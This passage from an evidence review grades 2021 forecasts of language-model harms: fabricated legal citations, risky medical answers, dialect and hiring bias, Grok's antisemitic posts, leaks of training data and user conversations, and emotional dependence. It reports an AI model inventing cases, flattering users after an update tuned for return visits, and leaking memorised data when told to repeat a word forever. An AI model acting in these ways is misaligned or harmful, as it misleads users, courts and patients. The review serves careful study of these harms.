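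eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) gives the total in early June 2025 as 149. By December it was 712, according to Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and Charlotin was finding five or six new cases a day. After the cut-off, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put the total at 1,600 in June 2026, from 35 countries. That is an average of about 94 new cases a month in the second half of 2025 and about 150 a month in the next six months. Volunteers contribute many of the cases, so part of the growth may come from more people looking.

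People representing themselves accounted for 60% of the American cases in the database, according to an analysis described in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Of 3,609 errors, 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a vendor of legal AI.

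Courts are usually lenient. Of 50 rulings in the database from 4 to 17 November 2025, 21 list no penalty and another 13 only a warning or admonishment. A Colorado lawyer received the largest financial penalty of the 50, a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. Other courts referred lawyers to their professional regulator, and one permanently dismissed a self-represented man's complaint against a bank.

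These mistakes can harm people who had no part in them. Cronkite News (2025) reported that a judge in Arizona found 12 of the 19 cases cited in an appeal over a Social Security claim to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". The claimant depended on that brief, and opponents have to pay someone to look for cases that don't exist. Judges have made the same mistake, with wider consequences. Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order in November 2025 because it contained false quotations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi who blocked a state law in an order that included invented passages of the law and statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and in October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from the judge.

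Connecting a model to a library of real cases reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools built this way still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers.

Weidinger and colleagues warned that false legal information could cost users money, and this forecast has been borne out. They were thinking of bad advice about what the law allows, such as which drugs or weapons a person may own, and did not discuss invented citations as a danger in court. But in a sample dialogue in their entry on unethical actions, a model does cite a non-existent study, "VanDjik, 2021", in support of violence between spouses.

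### Medical advice

The best-documented medical injury is a case of bromide poisoning. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide he bought online and took it for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, over 200 times the top of the normal range. He had hallucinations, tried to escape from hospital and spent three weeks there before he recovered.

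His doctors never saw the conversation, but the man recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors put a similar question to GPT-3.5, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. ChatGPT's answer to the man may therefore have contained nothing false. The DeepMind entry covers answers that leave out critical information as well as wrong ones, so it allows for this possibility.

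A single case can't show how often chatbots injure people. Most medical harm from a bad answer would also be harder to trace than a rare poisoning. In the DeepMind report's example, a model tells someone with symptoms of an aneurysm that they are probably hungover. If that person died at home, a doctor might never learn about the chatbot.

Experiments give a better idea of how well patients do. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone from the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using their usual methods, such as a web search. Users often left out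 important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the reply.

Professionals may gain more from language models than patients who use them alone. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some staff had a tool built on GPT-4o that warned them of possible mistakes. Those staff made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than staff without the tool, though patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI helped run the study. The staff made the decisions themselves and could dismiss a bad warning, which a patient alone at home is less able to do.

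The medical forecast was partly correct. At least one serious injury happened much as forecast, but the evidence is too limited to show harm on a large scale.

### Can a more accurate model do more harm?

Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time. People would come to rely on the better model, so its rare mistakes would have more serious consequences. Whether this is true depends on four quantities:

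$$H = N \times e \times u \times s$$

Here $H$ is the total harm, $N$ the number of answers, $e$ the share that are wrong, $u$ the share of wrong answers that users accept unchecked, and $s$ the average damage from each accepted wrong answer. The better model has an error rate of 1% instead of 50%, so it causes more harm only if its product of $N$, $u$ and $s$ is more than 50 times as large as the other model's. The figures below are invented and leave out $s$.

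| Model | Answers | Wrong | Wrong answers accepted unchecked | False answers believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| Right 99% of the time, same use | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 8 |
| Right 99% of the time, 20 times the use | 20,000 | 1% | 80% | 160 |

With equal use, the claim fails by a wide margin, even though people trust the better model four times as much. Trust alone could reverse the result only if users accepted fewer than 2% of the weaker model's errors. The claim holds in the last row because people use the better model more. It would also hold with equal use if people asked the better model more serious questions, so that each of its mistakes did more than 12.5 times as much damage. That is plausible, since few people would ask a model about chest pain if they expected its answer to be wrong half the time.

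Even in the last row, each answer from the better model is much less likely to leave the user with a false belief (0.8% instead of 10%). The calculation also omits the 19,800 correct answers and whatever people would have consulted otherwise.

Usage has grown fast enough that total harm could rise even as accuracy improves. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled between February and October 2025, while the share of news answers with significant problems in the BBC's tests fell by about a quarter. If questions per user and checking habits had stayed the same, the number of flawed answers would have risen by about 45%. This is only a rough illustration, because the dates don't match exactly and the BBC tested four assistants, not just ChatGPT.

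How often people check AI answers is the least well-measured part of the calculation. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and people may overstate how careful they are. The Pew Research Center recorded what 900 American adults did online in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it on just 1% of visits. Some may have checked elsewhere, and many searches are too trivial to need checking. In the BBC's survey, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

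None of these studies shows whether people check less as a model improves, so the 99% claim still can't be graded. Finding an error does not always make people more careful. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught invented quotations in a draft Claude had written. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it, and the judge found seven more.

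## Stereotypes, toxic language and leaked private data

The DeepMind report listed discrimination and toxic language first, and in 2021 these harms had the most evidence. Weidinger and colleagues traced both to the training text, since a model that matches it closely also reproduces its prejudice. Some of that prejudice reflects the unequal societies the text comes from, and some arises because certain communities wrote little of it. They expected models to produce slurs and stereotypes, and tools that sort job applications to treat applicants unfairly.

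### Open and hidden prejudice

The best-known measurement is in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), which ran the prompt "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to..." through GPT-3 100 times. GPT-3 completed the analogy with "terrorist" or a variant 23% of the time. The equivalent prompt for "Jewish" produced "money" 5% of the time. The 23% comes from a single oddly worded prompt, but a plainer one gave a worse result. When GPT-3 continued the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a", 66 of 100 continuations contained violent words, compared with about 15% when "Christians" replaced "Muslims".

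OpenAI then began training its models to give the kinds of answers people preferred when they compared several responses to the same request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the first such model, InstructGPT, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) points out that InstructGPT showed no major improvement on general tests of bias.

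*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the test about Muslims on InstructGPT and found few violent continuations. When the prompts replaced the names of religions with invented people who had typical Muslim, Christian or other names, violent continuations became several times more common and the bias against Muslims reappeared. ChatGPT, the later model, was many times more biased than InstructGPT when the prompt named the religion, though still less biased than GPT-3.

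The most influential study of hidden prejudice, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), used 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard American English. The researchers asked 12 models, the newest being a 2023 version of GPT-4, to describe the person who had written each text. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 used words such as "passionate" and "intelligent". But its top words for the writers of the African American English tweets included "suspicious" and "aggressive", although the prompts did not mention race.

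In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of standard speakers. For murder, they sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers to death, compared with 22.8% of standard speakers. No court decides cases like this, so the figures measure the strength of an association rather than harm to defendants.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been through preference training. The training made the model's descriptions of African Americans as a named group more positive but barely changed its judgement of the dialect. The researchers rated the adjectives each model most strongly associated with the group and with dialect speakers, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for the named group and from −1.15 to −1.03 for dialect speakers, which was not a statistically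 significant change.

These models are now old, but two studies published after the cut-off found the same prejudice in newer ones. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, put 260 sentences to ten models that anyone can download, in four varieties of English. The models had to judge the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers compared the probability of each adjective after the two versions of a sentence:

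$$q = \log P(\text{adjective} \mid \text{dialect}) - \log P(\text{adjective} \mid \text{standard American})$$

If $q$ is above zero for "messy", the model associates that word more with the dialect. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means the dialect makes the word twice as likely. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English when the writer was a prospective tenant, but worse in the more personal settings, which suggests that a dialect's prestige matters as well as its speakers' race. One weakness is that a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them.

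In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models score the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects was wider when a model saw both tweets together, as it might when ranking applicants, and wider still when the researchers named the dialects. Preference training therefore hasn't removed all open prejudice, even if models speak well of African Americans when asked about them directly.

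### Hiring and advice

Tests with names on job applications give a more mixed picture. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. The model had to say whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. Most pairs received the same answer twice, so the gap depends on the rest. GPT-3.5 chose only the White-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

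$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.12\%$$

That is slightly larger than the gap of 1.6 percentage points in an experiment with human recruiters at large American companies. Every later model showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black-named applicants. The largest of these gaps was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model from 2024. The table gives results for some of the models tested for both race and gender.

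| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | no clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine the training itself. Developers have also known about this kind of test for years, because economists have used matched names to study human recruiters since 2004.

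Studies with other designs found different results. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An et al., 2025) had models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied details. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower, and the differences would change an applicant's chance of selection by about one to three percentage points. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description, and found that the models favoured White names in 85% of comparisons. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that a preference for women is widespread, but cites one study in which ChatGPT followed the male-oriented wording of job advertisements.

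Bias can also affect advice. For *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova and colleagues asked models what starting salary a job applicant should request. In the most striking example, OpenAI's o3 advised a man applying for a senior medical post in Denver to ask for $400,000 and a woman with the same background to ask for $280,000. When models answered exam questions in the role of a man or a woman, their scores hardly differed, so an ordinary test would have missed the bias.

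The forecast about stereotypes and discrimination was partly correct. Language models are still prejudiced in ways that are harder to see, but in hiring, which groups they favor now depends on the model and the task. By the end of 2025, nobody had shown how many people had lost a job or a home because of a language model. Court cases may yet provide evidence. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims, still unproven, that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

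### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". It also linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a change to the instructions that Grok received with each request. For about 16 hours, these included statements that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company said this had led Grok to copy extremist views from users, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. A few days before the incident, xAI had also added a line to Grok's published instructions against avoiding "politically incorrect" claims if they were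 well supported. It removed that line on the day of the posts.

xAI's account of its own failure is incomplete, because Grok must have learned to write in this style from somewhere, and its training text is the obvious source. But the model had not been posting such things at this rate before xAI changed its instructions. In May 2025 Grok had raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, and xAI also blamed that on a change to Grok's instructions, which it said was unauthorised.

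The DeepMind entry on toxic language focuses on training data and the difficulty of filtering it. It does not cover an operator loosening the restraints on a working product. Dinan and colleagues came closer in 2021 when they described the yea-sayer effect, in which a chatbot goes along with a user's harmful content. OpenAI also came closer when it found that InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be, since the output of a model that follows instructions well depends more on who writes them. The DeepMind forecast was partly correct. Unprompted abuse became rare in the main chatbots, and the worst public case had a different cause from the one forecast.

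### Languages, access and gendered assistants

Weidinger and colleagues wrote that models performed better in English and Mandarin Chinese than in other languages, because developers had more text and more commercial reason to serve those speakers. Models have improved in many languages since 2021, but the gap has lasted, as forecast. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) put identical questions to 36 models in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3% between widely used languages and those with little digital text.

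The report also warned that models would present the norms of some groups as universal. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared five OpenAI models' answers to questions about values with survey data from 107 countries. The models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's survey data in most cases, so the warning is partly borne out.

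The forecast of unequal access was also correct. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that people in Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as the size of the country's working-age population would predict, while people in Nigeria used it 0.2 times as much. The gap may be narrowing for free products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest.

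The forecast about gendered assistants has held up less well, though it was partly borne out. In 2021 the evidence came from voice assistants that companies presented as female and submissive. The leading chatbots of 2025 mostly had names without an obvious gender, and ChatGPT offered both male and female voices. The stereotype persisted in companion products such as Ani, a flirtatious animated woman that xAI added to Grok in July 2025. There is little evidence on whether such characters change how users treat women.

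### Memorised data and inferred traits

A model can repeat personal details from its training text word for word. Weidinger and colleagues already cited a real case, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. In their 2022 version, they added that GPT-2 had produced phone numbers and email addresses, and that Copilot had revealed working access keys for online services.

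*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that preference training had not stopped ChatGPT from leaking its training data, although it had seemed to. When the researchers told ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually stopped and began to output training text, including real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. As with dialect prejudice, training had changed the model's usual behaviour without removing what it had learned.

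The claim about memorised data has proved partly correct. Language models do memorise personal data and have revealed it, but much of the recovered material was already on the web, and few people are known to have been harmed by such a leak since 2021. Memorisation has caused far more legal trouble over copyright than over privacy.

The second privacy claim was that models would correctly infer facts that a person had never disclosed. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested this by having GPT-4 guess traits such as location, income and sex from the comments in 520 Reddit profiles. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the researchers estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as human investigators. People had set the correct answers by reading the same public profiles, so the test included only traits that a careful reader could work out.

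Models can infer private traits, as the report anticipated. We cannot judge whether this has harmed anyone, because people seldom find out that an employer or a government has profiled them.

### Leaks from users' own conversations

By the end of 2025, the larger practical leaks had come from what people typed into chatbots. Software faults caused some of them. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and it may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories.

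Other leaks came from features for sharing conversations. In July 2025 *Fast Company* found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations through Google, some about mental health and relationships. The users had ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but many had probably not understood what this meant. OpenAI withdrew the option. In August *Forbes* reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Grok's users had not been warned that sharing a link could make the conversation public.

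Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to users' conversations. In May 2025 a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The general duty to keep new conversations ended in September, but in November the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Strict rules limit who can read them, so this is not a leak in the ordinary sense, but strangers may still be able to read a conversation after the user has deleted it.

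The DeepMind list came close to describing conversation leaks. Its information hazards all start from training data, but an entry on human-computer interaction says that people may reveal thoughts and emotions to a chatbot, especially a human-like one, and that somebody could capture this information for surveillance or to build addictive products. The entry does not discuss accidental publication, security failures or legal demands. The list therefore underweighted conversation leaks. A company that followed its privacy advice would have focused on cleaning training data and left stored conversations exposed.

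## Human-like chatbots, misplaced trust and dependence

One of the six areas in the DeepMind report covered harms that come from conversation itself. Weidinger and colleagues argued that people may credit a fluent chatbot with empathy, reasoning and a stable identity, even when they know it is not human, and so trust it too much. They also expected users to reveal thoughts and feelings that would otherwise be hard to obtain. In one paragraph, they warned that a chatbot tuned to the measures that video and games platforms use to recommend content might encourage excessive use and leave people worse off.

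The report labelled all four claims as anticipated, and the evidence for them was thin. A 2012 study supported the claim about people who know they are dealing with a machine. A 2019 experiment found that people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. The warning about excessive use relied on research into online video. Weidinger and colleagues called research on how people interact with powerful language systems "sparse". Their 2022 version left out specialised products such as psychotherapy chatbots but kept general conversational agents, so the grades here apply to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

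### Trust in human-like chatbots

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about trust on 2,400 people in six countries. All of them knew they were talking to an AI system, GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a human name, an informal style, varying response times and warm replies. The least human-like version had a robot icon and used a neutral, factual tone.

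Participants rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and sent it more messages. But they did not trust it more. In a game where they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, both versions received almost the same amount. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not differ clearly, although DeepMind had argued that a human-like manner would inflate them. Results varied by country. Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions and Japanese participants reported less, but each version had only about 100 users per country.

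The conversations covered everyday subjects such as food, which gave people little reason to rely on the answers. The researchers also did the work at Google, which sells a chatbot. More importantly, even the neutral version was fluent. In an earlier survey by the same team, 68% of 1,100 people found GPT-4o at least somewhat human-like, although its instructions stopped it from pretending to be human. The experiment therefore shows that extra human-like features add little trust, but it doesn't measure how much trust fluent language produces by itself.

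A longer trial also found a small effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and keener to build a relationship, or colder and more formal. They measured reliance with a score out of 100 that covered acting on the model's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. Warm versions raised this score by 2.7 points, although people did not find them more helpful.

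The evidence partly supports the claim that human-like language inflates trust. People do trust chatbots when they shouldn't, but a human-like manner seems to explain little of this misplaced trust. The evidence also supports the claim that people respond socially to something they know is a machine. When Kirk and colleagues gave participants the chance to say goodbye to the model, 44% did, although it took extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation.

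### What people tell chatbots

In the same trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model, including the coldest. Warmth added only 2.5 points. The subject of conversation mattered more. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics scored 4.2 points higher than people who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the difference was 9.3 points.

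*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study from after the cut-off, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days and measured how much they revealed about themselves. Participants revealed more as the days passed, and the increase was steeper when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants whose chatbot had this memory did not report disclosing more than the others, so people may not notice how much they are giving away. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel co-wrote both this study and the 2021 report.

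The DeepMind entry also suggests that people may confide in a machine because they do not fear its judgement, and these results fit that explanation. Companies have also begun to use what people tell chatbots. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would use conversations with its AI features to choose the advertisements and posts people see, excluding subjects such as health and religion. The claim about disclosure was partly right. People share a great deal, but mostly for reasons other than human-like design, and nobody has measured how much harm has followed.

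### The OpenAI and MIT studies

"Dependence" on a chatbot can mean spending a lot of time with it, needing it emotionally, losing a skill by relying on it, or letting it make decisions. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies of time spent with chatbots and emotional need for them.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than three million real ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the text. The analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. It compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

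Even among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most people rarely or never showed a given emotional cue, though a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, these cues mostly stayed level or became less common, but they increased for a minority of users. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. This study can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone dependent, because the researchers knew little about the rest of users' lives.

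The second study was a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, non-personal or free choice), which made nine groups. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

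The table gives some of the main results as regression coefficients, adjusted for people's starting scores, age and gender. Emotional dependence means distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Problematic use means compulsive use that damages other parts of life. The last column gives slopes for daily time spent with the chatbot, so the size of its coefficients can't be compared with those in the other columns.

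| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
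| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The groups differed by no more than about a tenth of a point. Voice users had slightly better results than text users, the opposite of what one would expect if a more human-like chatbot created more dependence. But this advantage faded among people who used the voices for longer, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

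Across all groups, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

The results for daily time attracted the most concern, but they are only correlations, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that time could account for:

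$$r^2 = (-0.217)^2 \approx 0.047$$

That is about 5%, and causation may partly run in the other direction. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more, though this correlation was even weaker (−0.09).

In a study of ordinary use, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when researchers assigned voice or text at random in another study, text conversations were more emotional. People who want emotional conversation probably choose voice, which would make voice look like the cause of the emotion in ordinary use.

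The trial is also a weak test of heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial was also too small to reliably detect rare, severe harms, such as the deaths that have led to lawsuits. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people has about a 9% chance of including at least one case.

### Attachment and loneliness in other trials

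Kirk and colleagues measured emotional dependence by comparing how much people liked the model with how sad they felt when conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, warm versions were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting was 6 points higher with warm versions and grew over the month. For 23% of participants, attachment rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency.

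Most of that 23% can't be due to warmth, because the pattern also appeared among people with cold versions. Warmth added an estimated one case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or about four percentage points. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

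Other experiments have found benefits. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative subjects, but leaves open whether the improvement lasts. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial published after the cut-off, students' loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among those with a chatbot designed to support well-being. Unlike the OpenAI and MIT study, this trial had a control group, so its evidence of reduced loneliness is stronger, though it doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot would have the same effect.

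None of these experiments lasted longer than a semester, and the one with the journal measured only how people felt right after a conversation. Longer follow-up comes mainly from studies of companion apps. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 Character.AI users about a year apart and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being.

### Tuning chatbots for return visits

Whether the forecast of excessive use comes true depends on what developers reward. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences in single exchanges, which is when a warm manner is most appealing. They tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderate level of warmth that produced the most attachment in their trial.

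Developers have also considered whether users return, as video platforms do. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had compared several versions of an update to GPT-4o that spring. OpenAI chose one that users preferred and were more likely to return to daily, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. In August 2025 OpenAI said its goal was not to hold people's attention, and it began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

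The evidence partly supports this claim. At least one developer used the kind of measure the forecasters worried about, and a small group of heavy users report signs of dependence. But no published study shows that tuning a general-purpose chatbot in this way caused excessive use. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 5.6 with the neutral one, and neither figure suggests excessive use.

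### How common emotional use is

Estimates of emotional use range from a third of the population to a fraction of one per cent. The highest figure below comes from a survey that Kirk and colleagues gave participants before their trial. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, has published the same figures. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classified whole conversations, and Chatterji and colleagues classified individual ChatGPT messages. In October 2025, OpenAI also estimated how many users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

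| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults who used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | The same, at least weekly | 8% |
| McBain and colleagues | Young Americans who had used generative AI for mental health advice | 13% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations seeking emotional support, personal advice or companionship | 2.9% |
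| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |

These figures can all be right because they count different things. Suppose 100 people each have 40 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 33 of those people have one emotional conversation. A survey would find that 33% of people had used it emotionally, while a company counting conversations would find that 0.8% (33 of 4,000) were emotional. The definitions also differ, since "social interaction" is much broader than mental health advice. And an automated classifier may miss a request for comfort inside a conversation about work.

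None of the first five rows measures dependence, since people can ask for advice about a break-up without being dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI's 0.15% figure comes closest, but it is based on the company's own definition and detection. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would still be about 1.2 million people.

### Judgement and skill

Weidinger and colleagues also worried that people would hand over control by trusting a chatbot "blindly". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) tested this kind of dependence, which concerns decisions rather than emotions, in an experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants had to solve a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of those working without GPT-4 found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had it. On separate tasks that suited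 the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. The tool had no human persona, which is further evidence that people can misplace their trust in a chatbot that doesn't seem human.

Akbulut and colleagues studied personal decisions. Their participants became more willing to follow the chatbot's advice over the five days, and by the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. In two of the three groups, comfort with asking people had also fallen. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't establish that the conversations caused the fall.

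Loss of skill needs a different test, in which people work with a model and then without it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study from after the cut-off, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant's users had not finished the work significantly faster. The study measured how much people learned in one sitting, not whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

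The DeepMind entries on human-computer interaction do not mention loss of skill. This harm may be easier to prevent than emotional dependence. In the Turkish experiment, students with ordinary access to GPT-4 later did worse in an exam. Bastani and colleagues gave another group a version that offered hints designed by teachers instead of full solutions. That group improved even more during practice than the first, and did about as well in the exam as students who had never used GPT-4.

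## Companion chatbots, suicide and delusion

The trials of emotional use lasted weeks and were too small to detect rare, severe harms. Evidence about deaths and delusions comes instead from lawsuits, medical records and companies' estimates of how many users are in distress.

### How close the 2021 texts came

The DeepMind report mentions "companionship agents" once, in a list of products that language models might make possible, but such products already existed. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce* (2020), Zhou and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their Chinese companion chatbot had talked with more than 660 million people. They judged it partly by how long conversations lasted. Replika, an American app that gives each user an AI friend or partner, was already using GPT-3.

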